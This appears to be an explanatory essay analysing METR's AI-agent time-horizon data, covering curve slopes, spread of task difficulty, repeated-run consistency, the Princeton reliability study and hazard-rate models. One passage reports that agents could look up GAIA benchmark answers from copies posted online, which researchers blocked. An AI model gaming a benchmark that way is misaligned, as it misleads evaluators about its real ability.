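One cause of a shallow slope is chance variation between runs of the same task. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so one run can make a mistake that another avoids. If an agent's chance of success falls slowly as tasks get harder, its curve will be shallow even when the time humans take measures difficulty perfectly.

The other source is the spread of difficulty among tasks of equal human time. METR's suite includes five public machine learning research problems, all rated at eight hours. In the results from METR's March note, Claude Opus 4.5 passed one of them every time and the other four in 50, 25, 25 and 0 percent of runs. An agent with a 40 percent chance on each of the five would seldom produce such uneven results.

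Kwa and colleagues altered a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of documents. They gave the files and folders meaningless names and no longer told the solver which report to look in. The time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34 percent to 50. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the misleading clue, it searched more widely.

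Part of this spread is common to different agents. Kwa and colleagues compared each agent's success rate on each task with the rate its curve predicted, and measured whether agents tended to beat or miss their predictions on the same tasks. The average correlation was 0.38. It would be near zero if the differences from the predictions came only from luck in individual runs, so most agents must find some tasks hard for their length. Because the correlation is well below 1, much of the spread could also come from luck and from tasks that happen to suit one agent and not another.

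An approximate formula combines the two sources:

β_curve ≈ β_task / √(1 + 0.35 · β_task² · σ²)

β_task is the slope for individual tasks, meaning how fast the agent's chance of success falls as a task's equivalent time grows. σ is the standard deviation of difficulty among tasks of equal human time, in natural-log units of human time. (It is a number here, unrelated to the function σ(x) in METR's equation.) The formula assumes a bell-shaped spread. The constant 0.35 comes from replacing the logistic curve with a very similar one, the cumulative normal curve, for which the average over the spread has an exact solution.

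Suppose β_task = 2 and σ = 1.5, so that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.5 times as long. Then β_curve = 2/√(1 + 0.35 × 4 × 2.25) = 2/2.04 = 0.98. The horizon ratio is 4^(1/2) = 2 for a task of typical difficulty and 4^(1/0.98), or about 4, for a task picked at random. The slope of the curve is about half of β_task, even though the agent's behaviour on any individual task is unchanged.

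Very different combinations lead to the same curve:

| Slope for individual tasks | One standard deviation of difficulty | Slope of the curve | Horizon ratio, typical task | Horizon ratio, random task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no spread | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 times | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 5.1 times | 1 | 1.4 | 4 |
| vertical (no chance) | 5.4 times | 1 | 1 | 4 |

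Agent B belongs in the top row and agent A in the bottom one.

The spread also limits the slope. However large β_task gets, β_curve can't exceed 1.69/σ. With σ = 1.5 the limit is 1.13, so the 50 percent horizon is at least 3.4 times as long as the 80 percent horizon, even for an agent whose runs on any given task always have the same result.

A steep curve therefore shows that an agent is consistent. Because β_task is never smaller than β_curve, the agent's success on individual tasks must also fall off sharply as difficulty rises, so chance matters only in a narrow band of difficulty. Likewise, where an agent's success rate is 95 percent, at most one task in ten can have a 50 percent chance of success, because more than that would push the failure rate above 5 percent. A shallow curve, however, could come from either an erratic agent or a consistent one facing tasks of very mixed difficulty.

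### Typical and marginal horizons

The two horizon ratios in the table are based on different kinds of horizon, which Jonas Moss calls "typical" and "marginal." The typical 80 percent horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal 80 percent horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time on a task picked at random from those of that length.

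For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of four hours, β_task = 2 and σ = 1.5, the typical 80 percent horizon is two hours and the marginal one is just under an hour. The chances of success on individual tasks show why:

| Difficulty of the task for its length | Success at 4 hours | Success at 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation easier | 95% | 99% |
| Average | 50% | 80% |
| One standard deviation harder | 5% | 17% |

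At four hours, the easier task gains as much as the harder one loses, so the average stays at 50 percent and the two definitions agree. At two hours, the easier task can gain only 19 points before reaching 100 percent, while the harder one loses 63. Averaged over the whole spread of difficulty, the success rate on two-hour tasks is about 66 percent.

Somebody handing over an arbitrary task needs the marginal figure. But people often know more about a task than its length, and then neither figure is quite right. This agent's 80 percent horizon is 27 minutes for tasks they can recognise as one standard deviation harder than average, and nine hours for tasks they can recognise as one standard deviation easier.

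### Moss's reanalysis

Moss (2026) refitted METR's TH1.1 data in a LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using a model that explicitly includes the spread of task difficulty. It is a version of a standard item response model, in which each task has a difficulty and a "discrimination", which is how sharply the task separates stronger AIs from weaker ones. METR's model instead has a slope for each agent and none for each task. In Moss's model, a task's difficulty has two parts, one that rises linearly with the logarithm of human time and a random one specific to the task. He estimated all of this jointly with the growth of ability over time.

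The random part was large, with a standard deviation of 1.51 on the model's own scale. A one-standard-deviation increase in difficulty is equivalent to making a task 4.7 times as long. In natural-log units of human time, σ is 1.55, close to the value in the worked example. A task two standard deviations harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task more than 20 times as long.

Moss concluded that typical and marginal 80 percent horizons differ by roughly an order of magnitude, and the figures he and his commenters discussed are even further apart:

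| Model | Typical, by Moss's model | Marginal, by Moss's model | METR's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 minutes | 5 minutes | 42 minutes |

The second row comes from a reply by Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original paper, who wasn't certain that the model was Opus 4.5. The typical figures are 26 and 22 times the marginal ones.

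A spread of 4.7 can't produce gaps of that size by itself. The gap is widest for an agent like A, whose results on each task don't vary by chance, so its typical 80 percent horizon equals its 50 percent horizon. To solve 80 percent of all tasks of some length, it needs a limit 0.84 standard deviations above their average difficulty, because 80 percent of a bell-shaped distribution lies below that point. This makes its marginal 80 percent horizon shorter than its typical one by a factor of 4.7^0.84, or about 3.7. Chance within tasks narrows the gap. If the spread of difficulty were the only cause, Moss's typical figures would imply marginal horizons no shorter than 6 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 30 minutes for Opus 4.5.

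The rest must come from something else in the model, most likely the discrimination. On a task that discriminates poorly, even a much more capable AI keeps failing, and such tasks lower the average at every length. Alexander Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March note, pointed out in the replies that this kind of model has to average over discrimination as well as difficulty. Kwa wrote that he wasn't sure why the marginal figure was so low.

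The 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also falls where METR has very little data. According to Kwa and colleagues, the single-step tasks in the original suite take people at most 30 seconds, and most of the others take more than four minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on the single-step tasks rounds to 100 percent. Moss remarked that about six minutes for the leading models seemed rather short compared with his experience of using them, but he was willing to believe it because getting something exactly right usually takes a few rounds.

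The choice of definition affects forecasts less than it affects the figures for current models. If growth is exponential, Moss expects an AI to reach an 80 percent horizon of one month in February 2029 by the typical definition and in October 2030 by the marginal one. That 20-month gap is between four and five doublings at his estimated doubling time of 4.3 months.

### Which of the two does METR report?

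Moss argued that METR reports the typical horizon and so overstates what current models can do at 80 percent success by about a factor of ten. He reasoned that because METR's model has no term for variation in difficulty, it must describe a task of average difficulty.

This is a mistake, because leaving the variation out of the model doesn't remove it from the data. When METR fits its curve, the results near one hour come from every run on every task of about that length, including unusually hard ones. The fit therefore pulls the curve towards the average success rate over all tasks of a given length, which is the marginal success rate, as the calculation for agents A and B illustrates. A typical curve requires an estimate of each task's difficulty, which Moss's model has and METR's lacks. Kwa made the same point in the replies and added that METR had no way to compute the typical figure.

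Nguyen and Fithian reach the same view from the definition. They define a success curve as the average success rate over tasks that take humans a given time, and METR's regression estimates that average directly. One of Nguyen and Fithian's own models estimates a difficulty for each task, so they have to average over the spread of difficulties to get the success curve. METR's regression treats all runs as independent, which they call "certainly wrong" because runs of the same task tend to agree. But they note that this doesn't necessarily make the curve wrong.

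Moss accepted in the discussion that his statement about METR was wrong. The updated post still has the claim in its title and summary, so readers who stop there will not learn that he has withdrawn it.

He maintained a narrower objection, that METR's figure isn't a proper marginal horizon either, because METR never explicitly averages over the differences between tasks. This objection has some merit, because the average of many logistic curves isn't exactly logistic, and Barry claimed only that METR's curve comes as close to the marginal one as its shape allows. A poor fit could put the 80 percent point in the wrong place. Still, METR's 15 and 42 minutes are both shorter than Moss's typical figures and within the range possible for a marginal horizon with a spread of 4.7.

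Barry had also built a Bayesian model, which gave marginal 80 percent horizons about twice METR's figures for recent leading models, whereas Moss's were many times shorter. Barry suspected that the difference came from how the two models treat tasks whose human time is only an estimate. Moss's spread of difficulty includes the errors in those estimates, while Barry's horizons refer to tasks that somebody has actually timed. Moss expected his own gap to narrow once the model allowed for uncertain human times. Korenblit, a data science student, has since added that to the model, but reported on the growth trend and not on the gap.

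So the marginal 80 percent horizon is less certain than any one of these analyses suggests, and METR's figure may well be too low. The evidence doesn't support the claim that it is ten times too high.

### What the slope does measure

The slope measures how sharply an agent's success rate falls as the time humans need for a task increases. It depends on the tasks and on how well human time reflects their difficulty, as well as on the agent.

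METR read the slope this way in its July 2025 comparison of benchmarks. Models had much steeper curves on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, than on METR's own suite. METR suspected that the hard problems in LiveCodeBench are harder in more ways than length. The curves for video questions were nearly flat. To test whether irrelevant footage explained this, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to answer the question. Each doubling of that length lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the margin of error included zero.

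SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with the prices that clients paid. METR found no significant relation between a job's price range and o1's success, so a curve of success against price would be almost flat. This is probably because price is a poor guide to which jobs o1 can do, rather than because o1 is inconsistent.

If an agent's slope measures how consistent it is, the slope should help predict the agent's results on new tasks. METR tested this by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results from the rest. Of all the curves it tried, the one that gave every agent the same slope predicted best. Pulling the agents' separate slopes towards a common value also improved the predictions, and a stronger pull improved them more. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison and found that the common slope did better on 11 of 12 measures.

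The differences between METR's published slopes seem to be mostly noise, so Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ratio of about 10 is weak evidence that it is less dependable than earlier models with ratios of 4 or 5. Agents might still differ in consistency, or even in their true slopes, by amounts too small to detect with about 230 tasks.

The underlying property is how well human time predicts a task's difficulty for AIs, which Nguyen and Fithian call "predictiveness." They consider it good if human time accounts for at least half of the variation in difficulty, as it does on METR's suite as a whole. This can be true despite the wide spread Moss found because the tasks range from about a second to 30 hours. With a spread of 4.7, an hour-long task is harder for an AI than a one-minute task about 97 percent of the time, but a two-hour task is harder than a one-hour task only about 62 percent of the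 time.

A better predictor of task difficulty would make the curve steeper without changing how often an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.

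## What happens when an agent repeats the same task?

An agent that repeats a task usually gets the same result. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the runs in METR's TH1.1 data by agent and task, and found that in 83 percent of the groups the agent either passed every time or failed every time. A curve like METR's would predict about 60 percent if a given agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human, and each run were independent.

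The prediction is as high as 60 percent because most tasks are far from any given agent's horizon. If an agent has a 99 percent chance of success on each of six independent runs, all six will have the same result 94 percent of the time. That falls to 26 percent at an 80 percent chance of success, and to 3 percent at a 50 percent chance. Near an agent's horizon, actual results differ from independent runs much more than the overall figures suggest. In METR's example of GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, all runs had the same result on about two thirds of the tasks.

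Unanimous results include consistent failures, and some of those may come from broken tasks.

Differences in task difficulty explain part of the agreement, but Nguyen and Fithian still had to add a correlation between runs by the same agent on the same task, even in a model that gives each task its own difficulty, shared by all agents. A task can suit one agent and not another, and a single difficulty score can't account for that.

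Because an agent's results on the same task are correlated, repeated runs give METR less information about its horizon than independent runs would. By a standard formula, n runs with correlation ρ carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs. If ρ were 0.5, six runs would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent runs. METR would learn more about the horizon by adding tasks than by repeating the same ones, though it needs repeated runs to measure consistency.

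Runs might also agree because of how METR carries them out. For example, runs launched together might all fail because of the same server fault. Zhao checked this by sorting runs into batches by start time and comparing pairs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. Pooled over all models, the extra correlation within batches was −0.04 in TH1.1 (95 percent interval −0.18 to 0.09) and 0.01 in TH1.0 (−0.11 to 0.12). The test found no sign that batches explain the agreement, but it is weak. In Zhao's simulations, it detected a true excess correlation of 0.1 at most 13 percent of the time.

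### Four successes in a row

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the probability that k independent runs all succeed is p^k, which is averaged over tasks to give pass^k. The probability that at least one run succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its average over tasks is pass@k.

Raising an agent's average success rate to the power k gives its chance of passing all k runs of a task only if every task has the same success probability, p. Estimating p for each task from a few runs and raising that estimate to the power k also gives a biased answer. If an agent passes five of six runs, (5/6)^4 is 0.48, but only 5 of the 15 possible groups of four runs contain no failure, which gives 0.33. Evaluators normally use the second figure because its average over many tasks is correct.

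GPT-5's results near its horizon show how far pass^k and pass@k can be from what coin flips would produce. Suppose that it always passes a third of the tasks, never passes another third, and has an even chance on the rest:

| Runs | All succeed, coin flips | All succeed, GPT-5 pattern | At least one succeeds, coin flips | At least one succeeds, GPT-5 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
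| 2 | 25% | 42% | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 6% | 35% | 94% | 65% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 33% | 99.6% | 67% |

With the GPT-5 pattern, pass^k levels off at one third as k increases, because the agent never fails a third of the tasks. Pass@k levels off at two thirds.

In *The reliability gap*, an October 2026 preprint, Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría measured how repetition affects the time horizon. As Zhao reports, he fitted pass^4 curves to METR's data and found the task length, in human time, at which an agent has a 50 percent chance of passing all four runs. This four-run horizon was shorter than the ordinary 50 percent horizon by a factor of 2.33 in TH1.0 and 2.39 in TH1.1. Both figures are geometric means over models, so individual agents may differ.

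At one extreme, an agent either always or never solves a given task. It would then pass four times any task it passed once, and the factor would be 1. At the other extreme, the agent has the same chance p of solving every task of a given length, independently on each attempt. It then has a 50 percent chance of four successes in a row when p^4 = 0.5, which gives p = 0.84, or odds of 5.3 to 1. On a curve with slope β, the agent reaches those odds at a human time 5.3^(1/β) times shorter than its 50 percent horizon. For β = 0.8, that is a factor of 8.

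The measured factor of 2.33 is much closer to 1 than to 8, though on a logarithmic scale it is about two fifths of the way from 1 to 8. The upper extreme depends heavily on the slope, and is 5.3 for β = 1 and 16 for β = 0.6. A factor of 2.33 therefore indicates more consistency in an agent with a shallow curve than in one with a steep curve.

A hypothetical agent with a 50 percent horizon of four hours and β = 0.8 would have the following horizons. The middle column assumes that the four-run curve has the same slope as the single-run curve.

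| Requirement | Every task a coin flip | Factor of 2.33 | Always or never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds, 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Four runs all succeed, 50% | 30 minutes | 1 hour 43 minutes | 4 hours |
| One run succeeds, 80% | 42 minutes | 42 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Four runs all succeed, 80% | 7 minutes | 18 minutes | 42 minutes |

With the measured factor, an even chance of four successes in a row is a much looser requirement than an 80 percent chance of one success. On tasks of 1 hour 43 minutes, this agent passes a single run 66 percent of the time and four in a row 50 percent of the time. Once it has passed a task, it has about a three in four chance of passing the next three runs too. If runs were independent, the four-in-a-row requirement would be the stricter one, because it would take about an 84 percent chance of success on each run.

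These results fit the GPT-5 example. On four-hour tasks, the invented agent passes all four runs 34 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent in the pattern of thirds. Both figures come from METR's data, so the match is not evidence about other kinds of task.

### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) provides direct evidence from other tasks. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. They left out the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them.

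Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the model's "temperature" to zero where the model allowed it, which turns off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words. The remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding errors that vary with server load. Agents in ordinary use often run at higher temperatures, so they might be less consistent than these results imply.

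The study scores outcome consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averages the scores over tasks. With five runs, a unanimous result scores 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that this formula corrects the one in the preprint, which gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all have the same outcome. A task with one failure in five runs therefore scored the same as one with a near-even split, and the overall score was the share of unanimous tasks.

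On the corrected measure, the 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87, with a median of 0.70. Assuming that the tracker's success rates come from the same five runs, the scores also give the chance that two runs of a task disagree, and the chance that a success is followed by another. Six of the 15 agents show the range:

| Success rate | Outcome consistency | Two runs disagree | Another success after a success |
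|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.85 | 9% | 94% |
| 79% | 0.87 | 8% | 95% |
| 53% | 0.73 | 17% | 84% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 28% | 72% |
| 28% | 0.69 | 19% | 65% |
| 17% | 0.80 | 13% | 63% |

If every run were a coin flip with the same odds, whatever the task, the last column would equal the first. The last column is well above the first for every agent, so on these benchmarks too, the outcome depends heavily on the task. The agents with success rates of 53 and 50 percent provide a real but less extreme example of the earlier two-agent comparison, since their runs disagree 17 and 28 percent of the time, respectively.

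Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low for all models and report a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k. In their example, an airline's agent approves a refund in three of five runs and refuses it in the other two, though the request and the policy are the same each time. A company could reasonably find even a 9 percent rate of disagreement unacceptable if customers are treated differently as a result.

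Still, these results are closer to the 83 percent unanimity in METR's data than the word "low" suggests. A task with mixed results scores at most 0.36, so an overall score of 0.87 means that 80 to 86 percent of tasks were unanimous. The range is 53 to 69 percent for the median agent and 30 to 53 percent for the least consistent one. The best agents in the Princeton study are therefore about as consistent as METR's average across all agents, and the rest are less consistent.

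The study also found that agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time they repeated a task, but in a different order. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, the mix of actions scored 0.77 to 0.90 and the sequence scored 0.58 to 0.78. Use of resources such as time and computing also varied, typically by about 20 to 40 percent of the average for a task. Two runs with the same outcome can therefore differ considerably in the resources they use and in how easy they are to audit.

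### Has reliability lagged behind accuracy?

The study's main conclusion is that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. An earlier version had reached a similar conclusion. *New Paper*, the researchers' AI as Normal Technology post announcing the preprint, described a modest improvement over 18 months.

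"Reliability" here means the average of three scores: consistency, robustness to changes in wording and tools, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. It deliberately excludes how often the agent succeeds, so an agent that always failed, and predicted that it would, could score highly. Reliability in the ordinary sense, a high success rate, rose with accuracy because the two are the same on a fixed set of tasks.

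The index has risen slowly partly because of how it is built. Robustness makes up a third of it, and robustness scores are already between 0.84 and 0.99, so they have little room to improve. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 percent, while the overall reliability score ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. A percentage point of accuracy isn't equivalent to a hundredth of the index, so comparing these ranges can't measure how far one has fallen behind the other.

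The four most accurate agents, with success rates of 75 to 80 percent, also have the four highest outcome consistency scores. Some of this is unavoidable, because an agent that nearly always succeeds has little room for its outcomes to vary. One way to adjust for this is to calculate how much of the total variation in an agent's outcomes occurs between runs of the same task. Based on the tracker's figures, that share is about 25 to 36 percent for the four most accurate agents and 34 to 56 percent for the other eleven. The most accurate agents therefore seem to be more consistent than their success rates alone would explain, at least on these two benchmarks.

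Among less accurate agents, however, accuracy isn't a dependable guide to consistency. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistency, mostly because it fails the same tasks repeatedly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs vary more.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency is worth measuring separately because current agents are far from perfectly accurate. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would not need a separate measure, since it would always succeed. They add that an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks is easier to fix and to guard against than one that fails on different tasks each time.

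That advantage depends on being able to recognise those tasks. In the study, agents reported their confidence after each task, and each agent was scored on how well its confidence separated successes from failures, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, and the agent with the highest success rate had one of the lowest. An agent may fail the same task every time and still give its user little warning, so the user may have to learn from experience which tasks it can't do.

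### Repeated success on longer tasks

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) defines reliability as consistent success over repeated attempts on tasks of varying duration. It reports that reliability diverges from the ability to succeed on a single attempt, which most benchmarks measure.

The four-run horizon gives an idea of how large that divergence could be on METR's tasks. The table uses the same invented agent, which has a 50 percent horizon of four hours, a slope of 0.8 and a four-run factor of 2.33. In Zhao's model, the factor for two runs is the square root of the factor for four, so the last column uses a factor of about 1.53.

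| Human time of the task | One run succeeds | Four runs all succeed | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 82% | 7% |
| 1 hour | 75% | 61% | 14% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 34% | 17% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 14% | 12% |

Whether this agent becomes less consistent on longer tasks depends on the measure. Its chance of four successes, as a share of its single-run success rate, falls steadily from nine tenths on 15-minute tasks to under six tenths on 16-hour tasks. But its results differ between runs most often on tasks near its 50 percent horizon, and less often on much longer tasks, which it usually fails every time.

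The Princeton results on GAIA show why the distinction between consistency and repeated success matters. Across GAIA's three difficulty levels, outcome consistency generally rose with difficulty for some agents and fell for others. The researchers think the rise probably reflects agents failing more consistently on harder questions. A study that measured only pass^k would have recorded that rise as a loss of repeated success.

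### Why the findings differ

Much of the difference between METR's data and the Princeton results probably comes from the choice of tasks. METR's tasks take from a few seconds to 30 hours, so any agent will succeed on every run of many tasks and fail on every run of many others. The same agent gets more mixed results on a benchmark whose tasks are closer in difficulty. Unanimity also depends on the number of runs, so rates are comparable only when those numbers are similar. An agent with an 80 percent chance of success on a task gets a unanimous result in 33 percent of sets of five runs but 41 percent of sets of four.

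The task may also change between runs. GAIA agents browse the live web, where pages and search results can change. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and may phrase its replies differently each time. These changes could cause some of the inconsistency that the study attributes to the agents.

Flaws in a benchmark can make agents look more consistent than they are. The Princeton team found that agents could look up GAIA's answers, for instance in copies posted online, and blocked three ways of doing so before the final version. An agent that looks up the answer is likely to pass every time. Removing the faulty tasks from τ-bench raised accuracy but didn't reliably improve consistency, perhaps because agents had already been consistent on those tasks, often failing them in every run.

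Finally, studies differ in whether they repeat the exact wording of a task. AI as Normal Technology described the preprint's five runs as using paraphrased instructions, which would mix the effect of wording with that of chance. In the final protocol, the five runs that measure consistency differ only in their random seeds, and a separate test uses paraphrases. For that test, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but the same information. Agents kept between 76 and 96 percent of their original success rate. METR's repeated runs use the same instructions each time, so its unanimity figure doesn't measure whether an agent would still succeed if the task were reworded.

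## Does the risk of failure stay constant through a task?

METR scores only the end result of each run, so its success curve doesn't show when agents go wrong. An agent might fail mostly at the start, while working out what the task requires, or mostly near the end, once small mistakes have piled up. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with deaths and breakdowns, describes such patterns with the hazard, which is the rate of failure among things that haven't yet failed. For AI agents, this rate is per minute or hour of the time a human would take to do the task.

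### A half-life for agents

The simplest possibility is that the hazard never changes. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that this is enough to explain METR's original results. With a constant hazard, the probability of success at a task of human time t is

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

and the 50 percent horizon, h, is a half-life like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of four hours succeeds at half of all four-hour tasks, a quarter of eight-hour tasks and an eighth of twelve-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

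Ord's rationale is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them can end the attempt. If an agent has a 97.2 percent chance of getting through each ten minutes of human work, it gets through 24 such stretches, or four hours, about half the time. The subtasks can be unequal, as long as an hour's work carries the same risk whether one treats it as a single task or as six ten-minute ones. This account would explain why an agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work less often. With a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work and the same for Tuesday's, it has a 25 percent chance of completing both. The account would also suggest that agents seldom recover from their mistakes.

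The constant-risk model has no adjustable slope, so it predicts the same ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon for every agent. If h is the 50 percent horizon and t is the 80 percent horizon, solving 0.8 = 2^(−t/h) gives t = 0.322h, a ratio of 3.1. METR had measured horizons of 59 and 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 3.9, while the constant-risk model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. That may be true for one agent, but Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six across the AI models they tested, and if noise were the only cause, some of those ratios should have been below 3.1.

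Ord judged the fit by drawing exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents. These fitted better than METR's curves for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the constant-hazard model because it was simpler, with one parameter instead of two, and asked for a formal comparison.

A constant hazard would also explain why the 50 and 80 percent horizons grew at the same rate, since halving the hazard doubles both. This scaling holds only when the hazard is constant. The web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) mistakenly extends it to survival curves of any shape, claiming that if the hazard is lower by some factor at all times, every horizon is longer by the same factor. For the invented agent with β = 1, halving the hazard throughout would triple the 50 percent horizon and multiply the 80 percent horizon by 2.25. Equal growth means that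 the curve is keeping its shape, which can also happen when the hazard rises or falls during a task.

### Adding a second parameter

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter, κ (kappa), to the constant-hazard model:

p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Each doubling of the elapsed human time multiplies the hazard by 2^(κ−1).

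According to Zhao, Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. Hamilton's estimate for people was below that range. At κ = 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter with each doubling of time spent on the task, and at κ = 0.9 it falls by about 7 percent. The horizon ratio is 3.1^(1/κ), so these values of κ correspond to ratios of about 6.6 and 3.5. Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six, which fall within this range.

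The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of four hours:

| Human time of the task | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 88% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |

The Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 gives a lower success rate on short tasks and a higher one on long tasks than a constant hazard does. METR's curve also has a falling hazard when β is 1 or less. For β = 1 the hazard is 1/(h + t), so it drops to half its starting value by t = h.

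Hamilton's results changed Ord's mind. In a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He didn't count the better fit as decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He described the κ estimates as clustered around 0.6, with little change over the years. On this account, newer models improved because their hazard was lower throughout a task, though it still fell in much the same way.

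Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a lower κ than other agents because its 50 percent horizon was very long but its 80 percent horizon was unremarkable. Hamilton's estimate of its κ was about the same as for the others. Ord suspected that noise explained the mismatch, which is a reason not to rely on the κ of any single model.

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's. According to Ord, the two fitted about equally well, with METR's slightly ahead. Ord still slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance. The choice of curve has little effect on horizons between 20 and 80 percent success, but a large effect at 99 percent.

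### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Neither fit shows what happens during a task. METR doesn't record whether an agent is still on course one, two and four hours into an eight-hour task. The points on the curve come from different tasks, and the curve could flatten because those tasks differ.

Suppose that the hazard is constant within every task, but that half of the tasks at each length are hard for the agent, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The success rates are then:

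| Human time of the task | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |

The hazard is constant within each task, but the last column alone makes it appear to fall. The success rate drops by 27 percent over the first hour. Between four and five hours it drops from 45 to 42 percent, only about 7 percent of what was left. By four hours the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so the remaining successes are almost all on easy ones, where the hazard was low from the start.

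Ord had already warned in a footnote to his 2025 paper that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, the combined curve will seem to have a falling hazard even if every task has a constant one. He doesn't return to the point in his 2026 revision. Moss's reanalysis showed that METR's tasks do vary widely in difficulty per minute.

Zhao shows how far the problem extends. Any METR curve with β of 1 or less is exactly what some mixture of constant hazards would produce. The case of β = 1 is the easiest to check. Let each task have its own constant hazard λ, and let these hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate is

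∫ e^(−λt) · h·e^(−hλ) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

with the integral running over all λ from zero upwards. This is METR's formula for β = 1. The invented agent with a four-hour horizon could therefore have a falling hazard in every task or a constant hazard in every task, and its curve would be the same.

To cover other cases, Zhao gives each task a difficulty multiplier, Z, and writes the agent's chance of success as e^(−Z(t/s)^κ_task). Here s sets the time scale and κ_task (Zhao's k) describes how the hazard changes inside a task, while κ describes the combined curve. Mixing tasks can only make the combined hazard fall faster or rise more slowly than the hazard inside each task, so the curve gives only a minimum for κ_task. A Weibull fit with κ = 0.6 means that κ_task is at least 0.6, so the hazard inside each task could be falling, constant or rising. In one simulation with a constant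 hazard in every task, Zhao obtained a fitted κ of 0.53, lower than the value that persuaded Ord.

Only a steep curve, with β above 1, shows how the hazard changes within tasks. No mixture of constant or falling hazards of this kind can produce such a curve, so the hazard within tasks must rise. Zhao's estimates of β exceed 1 for 15 of 32 models on TH1.0, including o3 and GPT-5, but they have no margins of error. On TH1.1, the estimate exceeds 1 for only one of 20 models.

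### Passing the same task twice

Repeated runs provide information that the curve lacks. If the hazard is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is as hard as passing a two-hour version once, because both involve two hours at the same risk. If the hazard rises during a task, the two-hour version is harder, because its second hour is riskier than its first. If the hazard falls, passing the one-hour task twice is harder, because the agent has to get through the risky opening twice.

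In Zhao's model, this reasoning holds for any mix of easy and hard tasks. The chance of passing a task of length t twice equals the chance of passing a task of length 2^(1/κ_task) × t once. Plotted against the logarithm of human time, the curve for passing twice is therefore the curve for passing once, shifted left by 1/κ_task doublings. The hazard is constant if the shift is one doubling, rising if it is smaller, and falling if it is larger.

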